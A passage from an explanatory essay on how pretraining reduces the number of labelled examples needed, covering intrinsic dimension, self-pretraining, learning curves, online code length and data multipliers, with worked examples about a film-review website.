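| BERT's original pretraining | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Original, then further pretraining on task text | 100 | 87.72% | 89.94% |
| BERT's original pretraining | 500 | 89.11% | 90.41% |

BERT's original weights were already a good basis for classifying sentiment. As the last row shows, BERT was about 89% accurate on IMDb with 1,000 labelled reviews and no further pretraining. This counts against the idea that BERT, originally pretrained on books and Wikipedia, didn't track sentiment until it had trained on reviews, so the results aren't strong support for the features explanation. If training had worked with 200 reviews, accuracy would probably have been between 50% and 89%.

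Accuracy of exactly 50% on a balanced two-class task suggests a failed run, but Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah report neither the training loss nor results for several seeds, so we can't be sure. If the run failed, more steps or corrected Adam might have produced much of the improvement. If the model overfitted instead, the further pretraining probably gave it better features.

The 38-point rise is therefore a poor measure of how much further pretraining helps. Comparing the two successful runs on IMDb is safer. With further pretraining, 200 labels gave an accuracy within 1.4 points of that from 1,000 labels without it. This is still a large reduction in labels, although it rests on one reported result for each setup.

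### Fine-tuning with 200 numbers

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers fine-tuning really needs to adjust. Instead of changing every weight separately, they set

weights = pretrained weights + fixed random projection of *d* numbers

The projection turns a short list of *d* numbers into a change for every weight. All *d* numbers start at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. For example, if a model has three weights, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, and *d* is 1, the projection is a list of three random numbers, say 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. If training sets the one adjustable number to 2, the weights change by twice these amounts, to 1.1, −0.8 and 1.6. Adjusting that number moves the weights along a line, but training can't change the line's direction.

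The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest *d* that gives good enough performance, which the researchers set at 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives their estimates for MRPC and for QQP, which applies the same task to about 363,000 pairs of questions.

| Model | Intrinsic dimension on MRPC | Intrinsic dimension on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
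| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-large has about 355 million weights, yet adjusting roughly 200 numbers was enough on MRPC when the method also learned how strongly to change each layer. Without that addition, the method needed 322 numbers.

The 90% target is less demanding than it sounds, because always giving the more common label on MRPC already scores 68%. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 90% of the examples right, the target is 81%, so the 200 numbers need to add only 13 points to that baseline, compared with the 22 that fine-tuning adds. Matching fine-tuning may take many more numbers.

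Even so, it is surprising that so few numbers work, because nobody chose the directions to suit the task. A random line through a room will hit a wall but almost certainly miss a thin wire. Similarly, 200 random directions are likely to lead to a good classifier only if good classifiers take up a large part of the space around the pretrained weights.

Aghajanyan and colleagues compared more than a dozen pretrained models and found that the larger ones generally had a lower intrinsic dimension, meaning that fine-tuning them well required adjusting fewer numbers. However, the models also differed in how they had been pretrained. To study pretraining itself, the researchers trained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell steadily on all six. Checkpoints with a lower intrinsic dimension also did better on new examples,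 but longer pretraining could have caused both.

More recent work applies the idea to larger models. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) replaces the random projection with LoRA and counts how many trainable numbers a model needs to reach a target score. It reports that training on more effective written-out reasoning lowers that count. *Less is More* (2025) uses similar terms for a different quantity, the local dimension of a model's internal states. Performance tends to improve after the average local dimension falls, but local dimension doesn't measure how many numbers fine-tuning has to adjust.

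### A bound that ignores the size of the model

A low intrinsic dimension also leads to a mathematical guarantee. The simple bound from learning theory depends on the number of classifiers that training can choose from. If each of the *d* numbers takes up 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of 16*d* possibilities, however many weights the model has. The pretrained weights and the projection don't add to the count because neither depends on the labelled examples. The logarithm of the count is proportional to *d*, so for *m* labelled examples the bound takes the form that Aghajanyan and colleagues give:

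test error ≤ training error + constant × √(*d*/*m*)

The table shows how large the last term is when *d* is 200. The middle column leaves out the constant. The right-hand column gives the simple bound, √((ln *N* + 3) / 2*m*), for 200 numbers of 16 bits each.

| Labelled examples | √(*d*/*m*) | Last term of the simple bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 3.33 |
| 3,668 (MRPC) | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

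With 100 examples, both values exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. The value of 0.23 for MRPC is misleadingly low, because the fuller calculation allows an error of 55% even after a perfect fit to the training set, compared with 32% from always giving the more common label. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't rule out memorisation here, because 200 adjustable numbers are usually enough to fit any labels on 100 examples.

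The bound also covers only models trained through the projection. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight independently, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown it stays within so few directions. Later researchers have used the same idea to get tighter bounds. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) cites informative bounds for single prediction tasks and for generative models, and extends the method to networks that learn several tasks together.

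With 100 examples, √(*d*/*m*) falls to 0.1 only if *d* is 1. The sentiment unit comes close to this. Suppose the website chooses one of the 4,096 numbers, one of 100 thresholds fixed in advance, and which side of the threshold counts as favourable. That makes 819,200 possible classifiers. With 200 labelled reviews, the last term of the simple bound is

√((ln 819,200 + 3) / 400) ≈ 0.20

If the chosen classifier gets 8% of the 200 reviews wrong, then with 95% confidence it will get at most 28% of new reviews wrong. This guarantee is loose but much better than guessing, and it is possible only because pretraining has already put most of the information the website needs into a single number.

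### Pretraining on the task's own text

One way to test these explanations is self-pretraining, which means pretraining a model only on the text of its own training set. The model first learns to predict hidden words in the training texts, then learns the labels for those texts. Because this adds no new text, any improvement over training from scratch must come from using the same texts in another way.

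Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, tested self-pretraining on ELECTRA-small, a transformer with 14 million weights, and compared the result with the standard version pretrained on books and Wikipedia. The right-hand column of the table gives the improvement from self-pretraining as a percentage of that from standard pretraining.

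| Task | From scratch | Self-pretraining | Standard pretraining | Share of standard gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 131% |
| QQP | 82.9 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 104% |
| MNLI | 65.5 | 78.4 | 82.3 | 77% |
| Discovery: choosing a linking word or phrase | 17.0 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 71% |
| SQuAD: finding answers in a passage (F1) | 15.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 | 78% |

Self-pretraining beat standard pretraining on seven of ten classification datasets, and on five with RoBERTa-base, a larger model. Pretraining on general text was more useful for judging entailment and answering questions, perhaps because those tasks depend more on knowledge that their training texts don't contain.

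Some of these gains may come from runs that failed when trained from scratch but succeeded after self-pretraining. On PAWS, a two-class paraphrase task, both models were exactly 50% accurate when trained from scratch and over 97% accurate after self-pretraining. RoBERTa-base trained from scratch on MNLI scored 31.8%, which is below the expected accuracy of guessing among three labels.

Krishna and colleagues also pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another. In 88% of cases, the other dataset's text gave more than half the benefit of standard pretraining, even when the subjects were quite different. This favours the starting-point explanation. But a dataset's own text usually worked best, as the features explanation would predict. The self-pretrained and standard models also made different mistakes, so they had learned partly different things, even on tasks where their scores were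 similar. On MNLI, exactly one of the two was right on 14.8% of examples, compared with about 7% for two models with the same pretraining.

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, found a larger effect on long sequences. On a version of IMDb in which the model reads each review one character at a time, a transformer trained from scratch was 64.27% accurate, and self-pretraining raised this to 89.27%. Part of that gain reflects a weak baseline. A larger transformer with a better way of representing positions reached 79.08% from scratch and 91.02% after self-pretraining, a gain of 12 points rather than 25.

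Neither paper measured intrinsic dimension, so the results don't test whether self-pretraining also leaves fewer directions to adjust.

### What labels alone fail to teach

Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, found that self-pretraining made the training examples easier to fit, which it shouldn't do if it works mainly as regularisation. They repeated five of the tasks that Amos and colleagues had used and looked more closely at two that use images, which the model reads as a sequence of pixels. On these two, self-pretraining also raised accuracy on the training examples, even in a single-layer transformer. Pretraining on a different dataset provided some of the benefit too. Both findings suggest that self-pretraining helps with optimisation.

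The difficulty seems to lie in attention. A model trained from scratch on the character-level film reviews, with every attention weight frozen at its random starting value, reached 65% accuracy, the same as when those weights could change. Training on the labels had apparently not made the attention weights any more useful. That result comes from one seed, and freezing attention did lower performance on one of the five tasks.

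In another experiment, they self-pretrained a transformer on CIFAR10 images, kept some of its weights, reset the rest to random values, and then trained it on the labels. They repeated this with five seeds.

| Pretrained weights kept | CIFAR10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 72.1% |
| Attention, normalisation and input layer | 71.4% |
| Layers that process each position separately, normalisation and input layer | 49.5% |
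| None | About 50% |

Almost all the benefit therefore depended on the attention weights. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) reports a similar result for image models pretrained in the usual way. A new model that received only a pretrained model's attention patterns and learned its own features could match the performance of full pretraining. This is evidence, at least for images, against the view that pretraining helps mainly by supplying features.

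Coser and colleagues also found, on a small artificial task, that self-pretraining taught attention to favour nearby positions, which was hard to learn from labels alone. They proved for a simplified model that, near the random starting weights, the loss on the labels can be insensitive to certain changes in attention that do affect the loss on hidden tokens. Self-pretraining also provides far more targets. On the character-level reviews it hides 15% of the characters, so a 2,048-character review provides about 307 targets, compared with a single label.

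This explanation applies to transformers that can't fit their training data from scratch, as with the long sequences. A network that already fits all 160 of the website's training reviews instead needs something that makes it rely on "dull" rather than "Tuesday", and a tendency to attend to nearby words doesn't do that.

Some evidence suggests that self-pretraining helps more when data is scarce. Amos and colleagues pretrained S4, a network designed for long sequences, on random subsets of the film reviews and of an image dataset, then trained it on the same subsets. The relative improvement from pretraining was modest with all the data but grew to as much as 30% with smaller subsets. However, Dai and Le's LSTM gained almost nothing from pretraining on the 8,500 short sentences in its own training set, and improved clearly only when they added millions of other reviews.

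The smallest classification dataset that Krishna and colleagues used, AG News, contains 27 megabytes of text. The website's 200 labelled reviews contain about 0.3 megabytes, which is probably too little to pretrain on alone. The hundred thousand unlabelled reviews contain roughly 130 megabytes, well within the range where self-pretraining worked, although those experiments also used far more labels.

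## Learning curves and the definitions of sample efficiency

A learning curve plots how well a method does on new examples against the number of labelled examples it trained on. Most claims that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed are based on such curves, but two people can read the same curves and report very different reductions.

*Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) reports that a simple formula fits the curves of deep classifiers well:

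test error = α + η × *n*^γ

Here *n* is the number of training examples. The exponent γ is negative, so the second term shrinks as *n* grows, and α is the error that remains however many examples there are. Small changes in the measurements can shift the fitted values of α, η and γ a lot, even when the curve hardly changes.

Suppose the film website's error is 0.05 + 5/√*n* when it trains a network from scratch and 0.05 + 1/√*n* when it fine-tunes a pretrained one.

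| Labelled reviews | Error from scratch | Error with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30% | 10% |
| 2,500 | 15% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 6% |
| 250,000 | 6% | 5.2% |

A vertical reading of the learning curves compares the two methods' errors at the same number of examples. Pretraining lowers the error by 20 percentage points with 400 reviews and by four points with 10,000. A horizontal reading compares how many examples each method needs to reach the same error. The pretrained network reaches 10% error with 400 reviews and the network without pretraining needs 10,000, so the data multiplier is 25. In this example, the multiplier is 25 at every level of error, even though the vertical gap shrinks to less than a point as the number of reviews grows.

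The horizontal reading is sensitive to small mistakes in the measured error where the curves are flat. If an unlucky test set raises the pretrained network's measured error with 400 reviews from 10% to 11%, the multiplier falls from 25 to 17. With 10,000 reviews, the same one-point overestimate cuts it from 25 to about 6. A one-point underestimate there gives an error of 5%, which the network trained from scratch never reaches, so the multiplier is undefined.

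Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, use a horizontal measure for prompts and leave it undefined in such cases. They also point out that a large equivalent number of examples doesn't necessarily mean a small error, because they compare each model only with its own learning curve.

A learning curve can also overstate how much more labels help if the small training sets get too few training steps, as in Mosbach and colleagues' three-epoch runs on SciTail.

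### Methods, models and tasks

A method's sample efficiency is how few training examples it needs to reach a given performance, but researchers also apply the term to models and tasks.

Researchers compare methods on a fixed task. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) does this for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal state. It defines a method's sample efficiency as the share of the improvement from 144 labelled rows per concept that the method still achieves with 6, 12, 36 or 72. This vertical measure can favour weak methods. A method that gains 2 points from the full data and 1.8 from a small part of it scores 90%, while one that gains 20 and 10 points scores only 50%, although it is better at both sizes.

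Comparing models requires keeping the task and training method as similar as possible. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) drew learning curves for BERT and for a system built on ELMo, a pretrained recurrent model. BERT approached its final performance with fewer training examples on both MNLI and SQuAD. Both models still needed about 40,000 examples to get close to their final performance, which the researchers found surprisingly many for pretrained models.

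One can also fine-tune a single model on many tasks to see which need the most labels. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) uses the term "data efficiency" to describe how many labels a task needs. It depends on both the task and the model, because a task that needs thousands of labels for one model may need few for another.

A separate line of research uses "sample efficiency" for how quickly a model picks up facts during pretraining. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, pretrained eight models on Wikipedia and counted how many sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital. They then fitted the chance that a model recalls a fact that occurs *x* times:

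probability of recall = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^α

A higher α means more efficient learning. α was 0.120 for the best model, which had 360 million weights, and 0.084 for the worst. For a fact that appears in 100 sentences, the formula gives a 49% chance of recall for the best model and 40% for the worst. The examples here are sentences of unlabelled text, so these figures don't show how many labelled reviews either model would need.

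### Examples needed to reach a threshold

The simplest summary of a learning curve is the smallest number of training examples that gives an acceptable result. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) defines an acceptable result as an expected loss on new examples no higher than a chosen limit. A minimum accuracy can be used instead.

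Practitioners usually want to know how many labels a method needs to reach a target accuracy. If the website needs 90% accuracy, the editor can compare the number of labels each method requires with the time available. The measure also shows when there isn't enough data. If no classifier reaches 90% with the 200 reviews, the editor can report that each needs more than 200, whereas ranking them by accuracy would still put one first.

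Its weakness is that the ranking of models can depend on the threshold. Yogatama and colleagues imagine one model that reaches 90% accuracy with 100 examples and never improves, and another that needs a million examples to reach 90% and then levels off at 92%. The first is 10,000 times as efficient at a threshold of 90%, but only the second ever reaches 91%.

To find the threshold efficiently, Whitney and colleagues suggest searching between dataset sizes that fall short and sizes that succeed. This works if more data never makes the classifier worse, but it sometimes does near the peak of double descent.

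### Area under the curve

Averaging the score over a range of training sizes gives the area under the learning curve. Because the average uses every size tested, one unlucky run changes it less than an unlucky run near a threshold would change the number of examples needed to reach that threshold.

Learning curves with different shapes can have the same area under them. Suppose one classifier is 80% accurate at every training set size up to 1,000 examples, while another is 60% accurate up to 500 and 100% accurate after that. Both average 80%, but the first is more accurate with 200 labels and the second is more accurate with 800.

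The area also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If the range runs up to 5,000 examples, sizes above 2,500 take up half of a linear axis and sizes below 50 only 1%. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, sizes above 2,500 take up 8% and sizes from 1 to 50 take up 46%. The area on a linear axis therefore mostly measures performance with plenty of data, while a logarithmic axis gives much more weight to performance with few examples.

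### Online code length

Online code length comes from information theory. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the website's reviews, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a model they share assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a label that the model predicts correctly and confidently takes few bits.

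Alice and Bob begin without a trained model, so the first label takes one bit to send if there are two possible labels. They then each train the same model on that label, using the same random seed, and Alice uses hers to encode the second label. They retrain on the first two labels before she encodes the third, and so on. Alice never has to send the model's weights, because Bob can reproduce the training.

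Suppose the model gives the correct labels of the first four reviews probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The code length is

1 + 0.74 + 0.32 + 0.15 = 2.21 bits

compared with four bits without any learning. A model that learns from few examples soon makes the remaining labels cheap to send. As *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) explains, the code length is the area under the curve of loss against training size. It is thus also an area, on a linear axis, but a smaller one is better.

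In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied this code to deep networks. Yogatama and colleagues proposed it as a measure of how quickly a language model learns a new task. Retraining after every label would take too much computation, so researchers send the labels in blocks. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) retrained at ten training-set sizes, roughly doubling from 0.1% of the data to 50%. Each model encoded only the labels between its training size and the next.

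Unlike accuracy, code length reflects both the final quality of the predictions and the number of examples it took to get there. It also has several weaknesses:

- It depends on the order of the examples, so a fair comparison needs the same order for every method or an average over several.
- A method that starts badly carries the cost of its early mistakes even if it ends up better.
- It grows with the size of the dataset if the labels contain noise. If 5% of the website's labels are wrong at random, even the best possible model spends about 0.29 bits per label, or 7,200 bits on 25,000 labels. Differences in how fast two methods learn can become small beside that total.

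### How the measures disagree

Yogatama and colleagues compared models pretrained only on unlabelled text with versions that had also trained on other labelled tasks, including question answering. They fine-tuned both kinds on SQuAD, where the model has to find answers in a passage.

| Model | Earlier training | F1 on SQuAD | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Unlabelled text | 86.5 | 102.4 |
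| BERT | Unlabelled text and other labelled tasks | 87.1 | 31.7 |
| ELMo | Unlabelled text | 81.8 | 113.0 |
| ELMo | Unlabelled text and other labelled tasks | 82.3 | 54.5 |

For BERT, the additional training raised the final score by only 0.6 points but cut the code length by more than two thirds. BERT without the additional training finishes 4.2 points ahead of ELMo with it, but BERT's code is nearly twice as long, so the two measures rank these models in opposite orders.

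Much of this difference comes from the first 10,000 examples. Models without the extra training had an untrained output layer, so the researchers encoded these examples without a model. The other versions already had an output layer for question answering, and BERT scored 62.9 before seeing any SQuAD examples. Yogatama and colleagues compare this to having learned what a question-answering task is. Measured by code length, this counts as faster learning, although it may have little to do with how well the model understands the passages.

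Voita and Titov found a similar reversal between two tasks. They trained a small classifier on ELMo's frozen word embeddings to predict each word's part of speech. For comparison, they also trained one to predict random tags, where each word had the same tag wherever it occurred. Accuracy was 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so by accuracy the embeddings seem to hold more information about the random tags. But the code length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones.

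The embeddings ignore context, so they can't show whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, which limits accuracy on the real tags. The random tags don't depend on context, but the classifier has to memorise them word by word. The code length shows that the real tags were easier to learn from little data.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. In ten versions of the experiment with classifiers of different sizes and depths, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of two of ELMo's layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

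Whitney and colleagues found that code length and a threshold can rank two methods differently. They trained classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits, using either the raw pixels or features from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns without labels to compress and reconstruct images. The code length in the table uses natural logarithms, and lower values are better throughout.

| Measure | Raw pixels | VAE features |
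|---|---|---|
| Loss with 60 labels | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Loss with 31,936 labels | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Code length of 31,936 labels | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 | 31,936 | More than 31,936 |

The learning curves cross. The VAE features are much better at first, and their early lead still gives them the shorter code after 31,936 labels, but only the pixels have reached the threshold by then. That is the largest size tested, and a slightly stricter threshold would have left both methods at "more than 31,936". Features from a network pretrained on CIFAR10 beat both methods on all the measures with the larger dataset, and reached the threshold with 3,395 labels.

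### Counting only the excess

Whitney and colleagues propose a compromise between code length and a threshold, which they call surplus description length. It adds up only the part of the loss that lies above a chosen limit:

surplus = sum over all training sizes of max(0, loss − limit)

Once the loss falls below the limit, further examples add nothing to the total. In the digit experiment, the surplus was 1,837 for the pixels and at least 1,705 for the VAE features. The second figure is a lower bound because the loss with the VAE features never reached the limit, so this measure doesn't determine which representation is better.

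Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the chosen limit with the final model's loss on new examples:

excess = code length − *n* × final test loss

If the website's 200 labels take 80 bits to send and the final model's test loss is 0.3 bits per review, the excess is 80 − (200 × 0.3) = 20 bits. Donoway and colleagues interpret this as the amount of generalisable information that training has put into the model. The expected excess is zero for random labels, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples. The excess can be negative if training continues so long that the model gets worse on new text.

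The excess is near zero both for a pretrained model that already does the task perfectly and for a model that learns nothing, so a low excess doesn't by itself mean efficient learning. The measure also depends on the training procedure, because a higher learning rate can produce worse early predictions but a better final model. Early progress may only reflect the model learning the required format, such as beginning every reply with "The answer is". Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

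*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same area between the loss curve and the final loss as a rough estimate of how much information a trained model contains. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this interpretation with a proof that the excess of the online code is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, under a suitable definition of that length.

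### How many labels different tasks need

In December 2025, Je and Raffel used the area under the curve to compare 30 tasks, including medicine, law, banking queries and logic puzzles. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples of each task. Each run lasted at most 500 steps, and they kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Median accuracy across the tasks was 49% before fine-tuning, 67% with 50 examples, 87% with 1,000 and 94% with 5,000.

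To compare tasks, they rescaled each curve so that 0 is the accuracy before fine-tuning and 1 is the higher of human performance and the model's best result. If a larger training set gave a worse result, they kept the better result from the smaller set. The area ranged from 0.165 to 0.770. Accuracy improved almost at once on some tasks, with 50 examples, but barely moved on others until the model had hundreds or thousands.

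| Task | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Best accuracy after | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85% | 90% | 0.165 |
| SST-2: sentiment of film-review sentences | 89% | 95% | 0.235 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 20% | 95% | 0.256 |
| Overruling: whether a legal sentence overturns a decision | 82% | 97% | 0.516 |
| Temporal sequences: puzzles about the order of events | 25% | 100% | 0.770 |

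Accuracy before fine-tuning predicted poorly how many examples a task would need. Its rank correlation with the area was −0.31, and with 30 tasks a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The two puzzle tasks in the table started at similar accuracies, 20% and 25%, but one had the third-lowest area of the five tasks and the other had the highest.

A classifier can be useful with few labels even when its area is small. On SST-2, the task most like the film website's, the model was 89% accurate without fine-tuning. Its area of 0.235 describes only how slowly it closed the gap between that and human performance of 98%. For tasks like BoolQ, where the whole range is five points, the area is also sensitive to chance. When Je and Raffel repeated the runs with other seeds, accuracy with 50 to 500 examples typically changed by two or three points, although the median change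 in area was below 0.02.

### From an area to a number of labels

To turn an area into a number of labels, Je and Raffel assume that every rescaled curve has the form

*f*(*n*) = *n*^*p*, with *p* = (1 − AUC) / AUC

where AUC is the area and *n* runs from 0 to 1 along the horizontal axis. The area under this curve is 1/(*p* + 1), which equals the AUC, as it should. An easy task has a small *p* and rises quickly at the start.

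The formula gives very different answers depending on the axis. Je and Raffel state that they measured the areas on a logarithmic axis, and their procedure for predicting the number of labels also uses one. The formula's *n* is therefore the logarithm of the number of examples divided by the logarithm of 5,000. The paper first defines the area, however, as a plain average over all training sizes, which implies a linear axis.

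For an area of 0.5, *p* is 1 and the curve is a straight line. It reaches 90% of the possible gain nine tenths of the way along the axis:

5,000^0.9 ≈ 2,100 examples

For an area of 0.8, *p* is 0.25. The curve reaches 90% at 0.9⁴, or 0.656 of the way along:

5,000^0.656 ≈ 270 examples

Wrongly treating the same areas as fractions of a linear axis gives 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500 labels and 0.656 × 5,000 = 3,280 labels. The second figure, for the easier task, is twelve times too high. If the areas under the same two curves were measured on a linear axis, they would be about 0.88 and 0.97, making the tasks hard to tell apart.

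The power curve is an approximation, and it seems to fit the easiest tasks badly. Temporal sequences has an area of 0.770, for which the formula predicts that 90% of the gain takes about 400 examples. But the model had probably solved this task with 50 examples or fewer. Joining the measured points with straight lines on the logarithmic axis gives an area of exactly 0.770 for a task that reaches its maximum with the first 50 examples, and the experiment couldn't have measured a larger area.

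### Predicting the area from 32 examples

Drawing the whole curve requires the very labels that one hopes to avoid collecting. Je and Raffel therefore looked for a way to predict the area from a few labelled examples, without any fine-tuning. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and find the 10% on which it is least confident.
2. Label 32 of those, chosen at random.
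3. Compute the gradient for each labelled example, which shows how the weights would have to change to improve the answer.
4. Measure how well the gradients agree for every pair of examples, and take the median.

Agreement here means cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the gradients (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a similarity of 0.8, so a step that helps with one example also helps with the other. When the examples' gradients are similar, a few examples should be enough to teach the task. To save memory, the researchers compute gradients for a small set of LoRA weights instead of the full model.

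For Llama, the fitted relationship is

predicted area = 0.310 + 0.545 × median similarity

Je and Raffel tested the method by leaving out one task at a time, fitting the line to the other 29 and predicting the area for the missing one. Gradient agreement on low-confidence examples gave a mean error of 0.086, which they report as 8.6%. This is a third lower than the error of about 0.128 from always predicting the average area of the other tasks. Similarity between randomly chosen examples gave an error of 0.124 and the model's average confidence gave 0.133, so neither was a real improvement on that baseline.

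The 8.6% is an error in the area, and the resulting error in the number of labels can be much larger. If the predicted area is 0.5 and the true area is within 0.086 of it, reaching 90% of the gain takes between about 1,500 and 2,700 examples. At a predicted area of 0.8, the same error gives a range of about 40 to 700.

Even so, the prediction can save work. When the target was 90% of the best attainable performance, labelling all 5,000 examples at the start wasted 2,602 labels on average. Labelling in stages and retraining each time wasted none but took five extra training runs. Labelling the predicted number of examples first, then adding more if needed, wasted 701 labels and took one extra run.

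The method is less reliable when a model can't reach human performance. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and MedMCQA, which draws on medical entrance exams, the model's accuracy stayed below about 75% of the human level even with 10,000 examples, and the method predicted the number of labels less accurately. The fitted line also differs between models, so each new model needs full learning curves on a range of tasks before the 32-example shortcut can be used.

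## The claim that 100 labels can do the work of 10,000

Howard and Ruder state in the abstract of their 2018 ULMFiT paper that their method, with 100 labelled examples, matches the performance of training from scratch on 100 times as much data. The film website's editor can label 100 reviews in an afternoon, while 10,000 would take about eight working weeks.

The figure comes from an experiment on IMDb, AG News and TREC-6. Howard and Ruder trained ULMFiT and a from-scratch classifier on training sets of different sizes drawn from each dataset, then compared the models' learning curves. One version of ULMFiT used only the labelled examples for its word-prediction training on the task's text, while another used all the task's text, labelled or not. The from-scratch classifier learned only from labelled examples.

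| Dataset | Extra task text for ULMFiT | Labels with ULMFiT | Labels needed from scratch | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | None | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| AG News | None | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| AG News | 100,000 articles | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| IMDb | 50,000 reviews | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The abstract gives the highest of these four figures and leaves out the 50,000 unlabelled reviews, though the introduction gives both IMDb results. ULMFiT also did much better than training from scratch on TREC-6, but Howard and Ruder give no multiplier. The extra text made little difference on that dataset because its questions are few and short.

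Our film website has a hundred thousand unlabelled reviews, so the multiplier of 100 is more relevant to it. A law firm with 100 labelled contracts and no unlabelled ones should look at the multipliers of 10 and 20.

The from-scratch classifier that ULMFiT matched with 100 labels wasn't very accurate. Even with about 22,500 labelled reviews, that classifier had an error of 9.93%, so ULMFiT with 100 labels presumably got at least a tenth of the reviews wrong. Howard and Ruder also don't report how much the result depended on which 100 examples they drew.

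A year earlier, Radford and colleagues had reported success with even fewer labels. They tested their frozen review model on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews. With as few as a dozen labelled sentences, the model matched some earlier systems, and with a few hundred it beat all of them. These results are averages over 100 runs.

The full training set has 6,920 labelled sentences, nearly 600 times as many as a dozen. But 600 isn't a proper data multiplier, because the earlier systems may not have needed all those sentences. If a system's learning curve was nearly flat by the end, it might have reached almost the same accuracy with half of them. (The dataset also has labels for individual phrases, about 77,000 labels in all, and any system that used those had more data than the 6,920 sentences.)

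### The multiplier changes along the curve

A data multiplier describes one point on a learning curve and can be very different at another. Suppose that with *n* labelled reviews the website's error is 2*n*^(−1/3) when it trains from scratch and 0.4*n*^(−0.15) when it fine-tunes a pretrained model. To find the multiplier, let *m* be the number of labels that training from scratch needs to match the pretrained model:

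2*m*^(−1/3) = 0.4*n*^(−0.15), so *m* = 125 × *n*^0.45

multiplier = *m* / *n* = 125 × *n*^(−0.55)

| Labelled reviews | Error from scratch | Error with pretraining | Labels needed from scratch to match | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 20% | 990 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 14% | 2,800 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.3% | 10.0% | 7,900 | 0.8 |

The pretrained model starts well ahead but improves more slowly, and beyond about 6,500 labels it does worse than the model trained from scratch. With 10,000 labels, it performs only as well as the model trained from scratch does with 7,900. Applying the multiplier measured at 100 labels would have given a figure of about 100,000. A multiplier stays constant only in special cases, such as when both models' errors fall towards the same floor at the same rate.

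Radford and colleagues' frozen model came close to this pattern on Yelp business reviews. With roughly 60 labels, it was slightly more accurate than a simple word-count classifier that scored 93.66% after training on all 598,000. But it barely improved with more labels, and a linear classifier overtook it, so the multiplier against that classifier is below 1 at the full dataset size.

The curves don't have to cross, though. *To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain* (Wang, Khabsa and Ma, 2020) compared RoBERTa with LSTMs at predicting one-to-five-star ratings on datasets of 7 to 19 million reviews. The table gives accuracy on Yelp for RoBERTa-large and a four-layer LSTM trained from scratch.

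| Training reviews | RoBERTa-large | LSTM from scratch | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 67,000 | 76.43% | 67.36% | 9.1 |
| About 670,000 | 77.94% | 73.78% | 4.2 |
| About 6 million | 78.85% | 76.37% | 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining has diminishing returns when labels are plentiful, and the shrinking gap in accuracy supports them. Comparing how many labels each model needed for the same accuracy gives a different impression. RoBERTa with 67,000 reviews was as accurate as the LSTM with six million, a multiplier of about 90. With 670,000 reviews, RoBERTa was more accurate than the LSTM ever became, so the multiplier is undefined. On two sets of Amazon reviews, the multiplier at the smallest training size was between 50 and 90.

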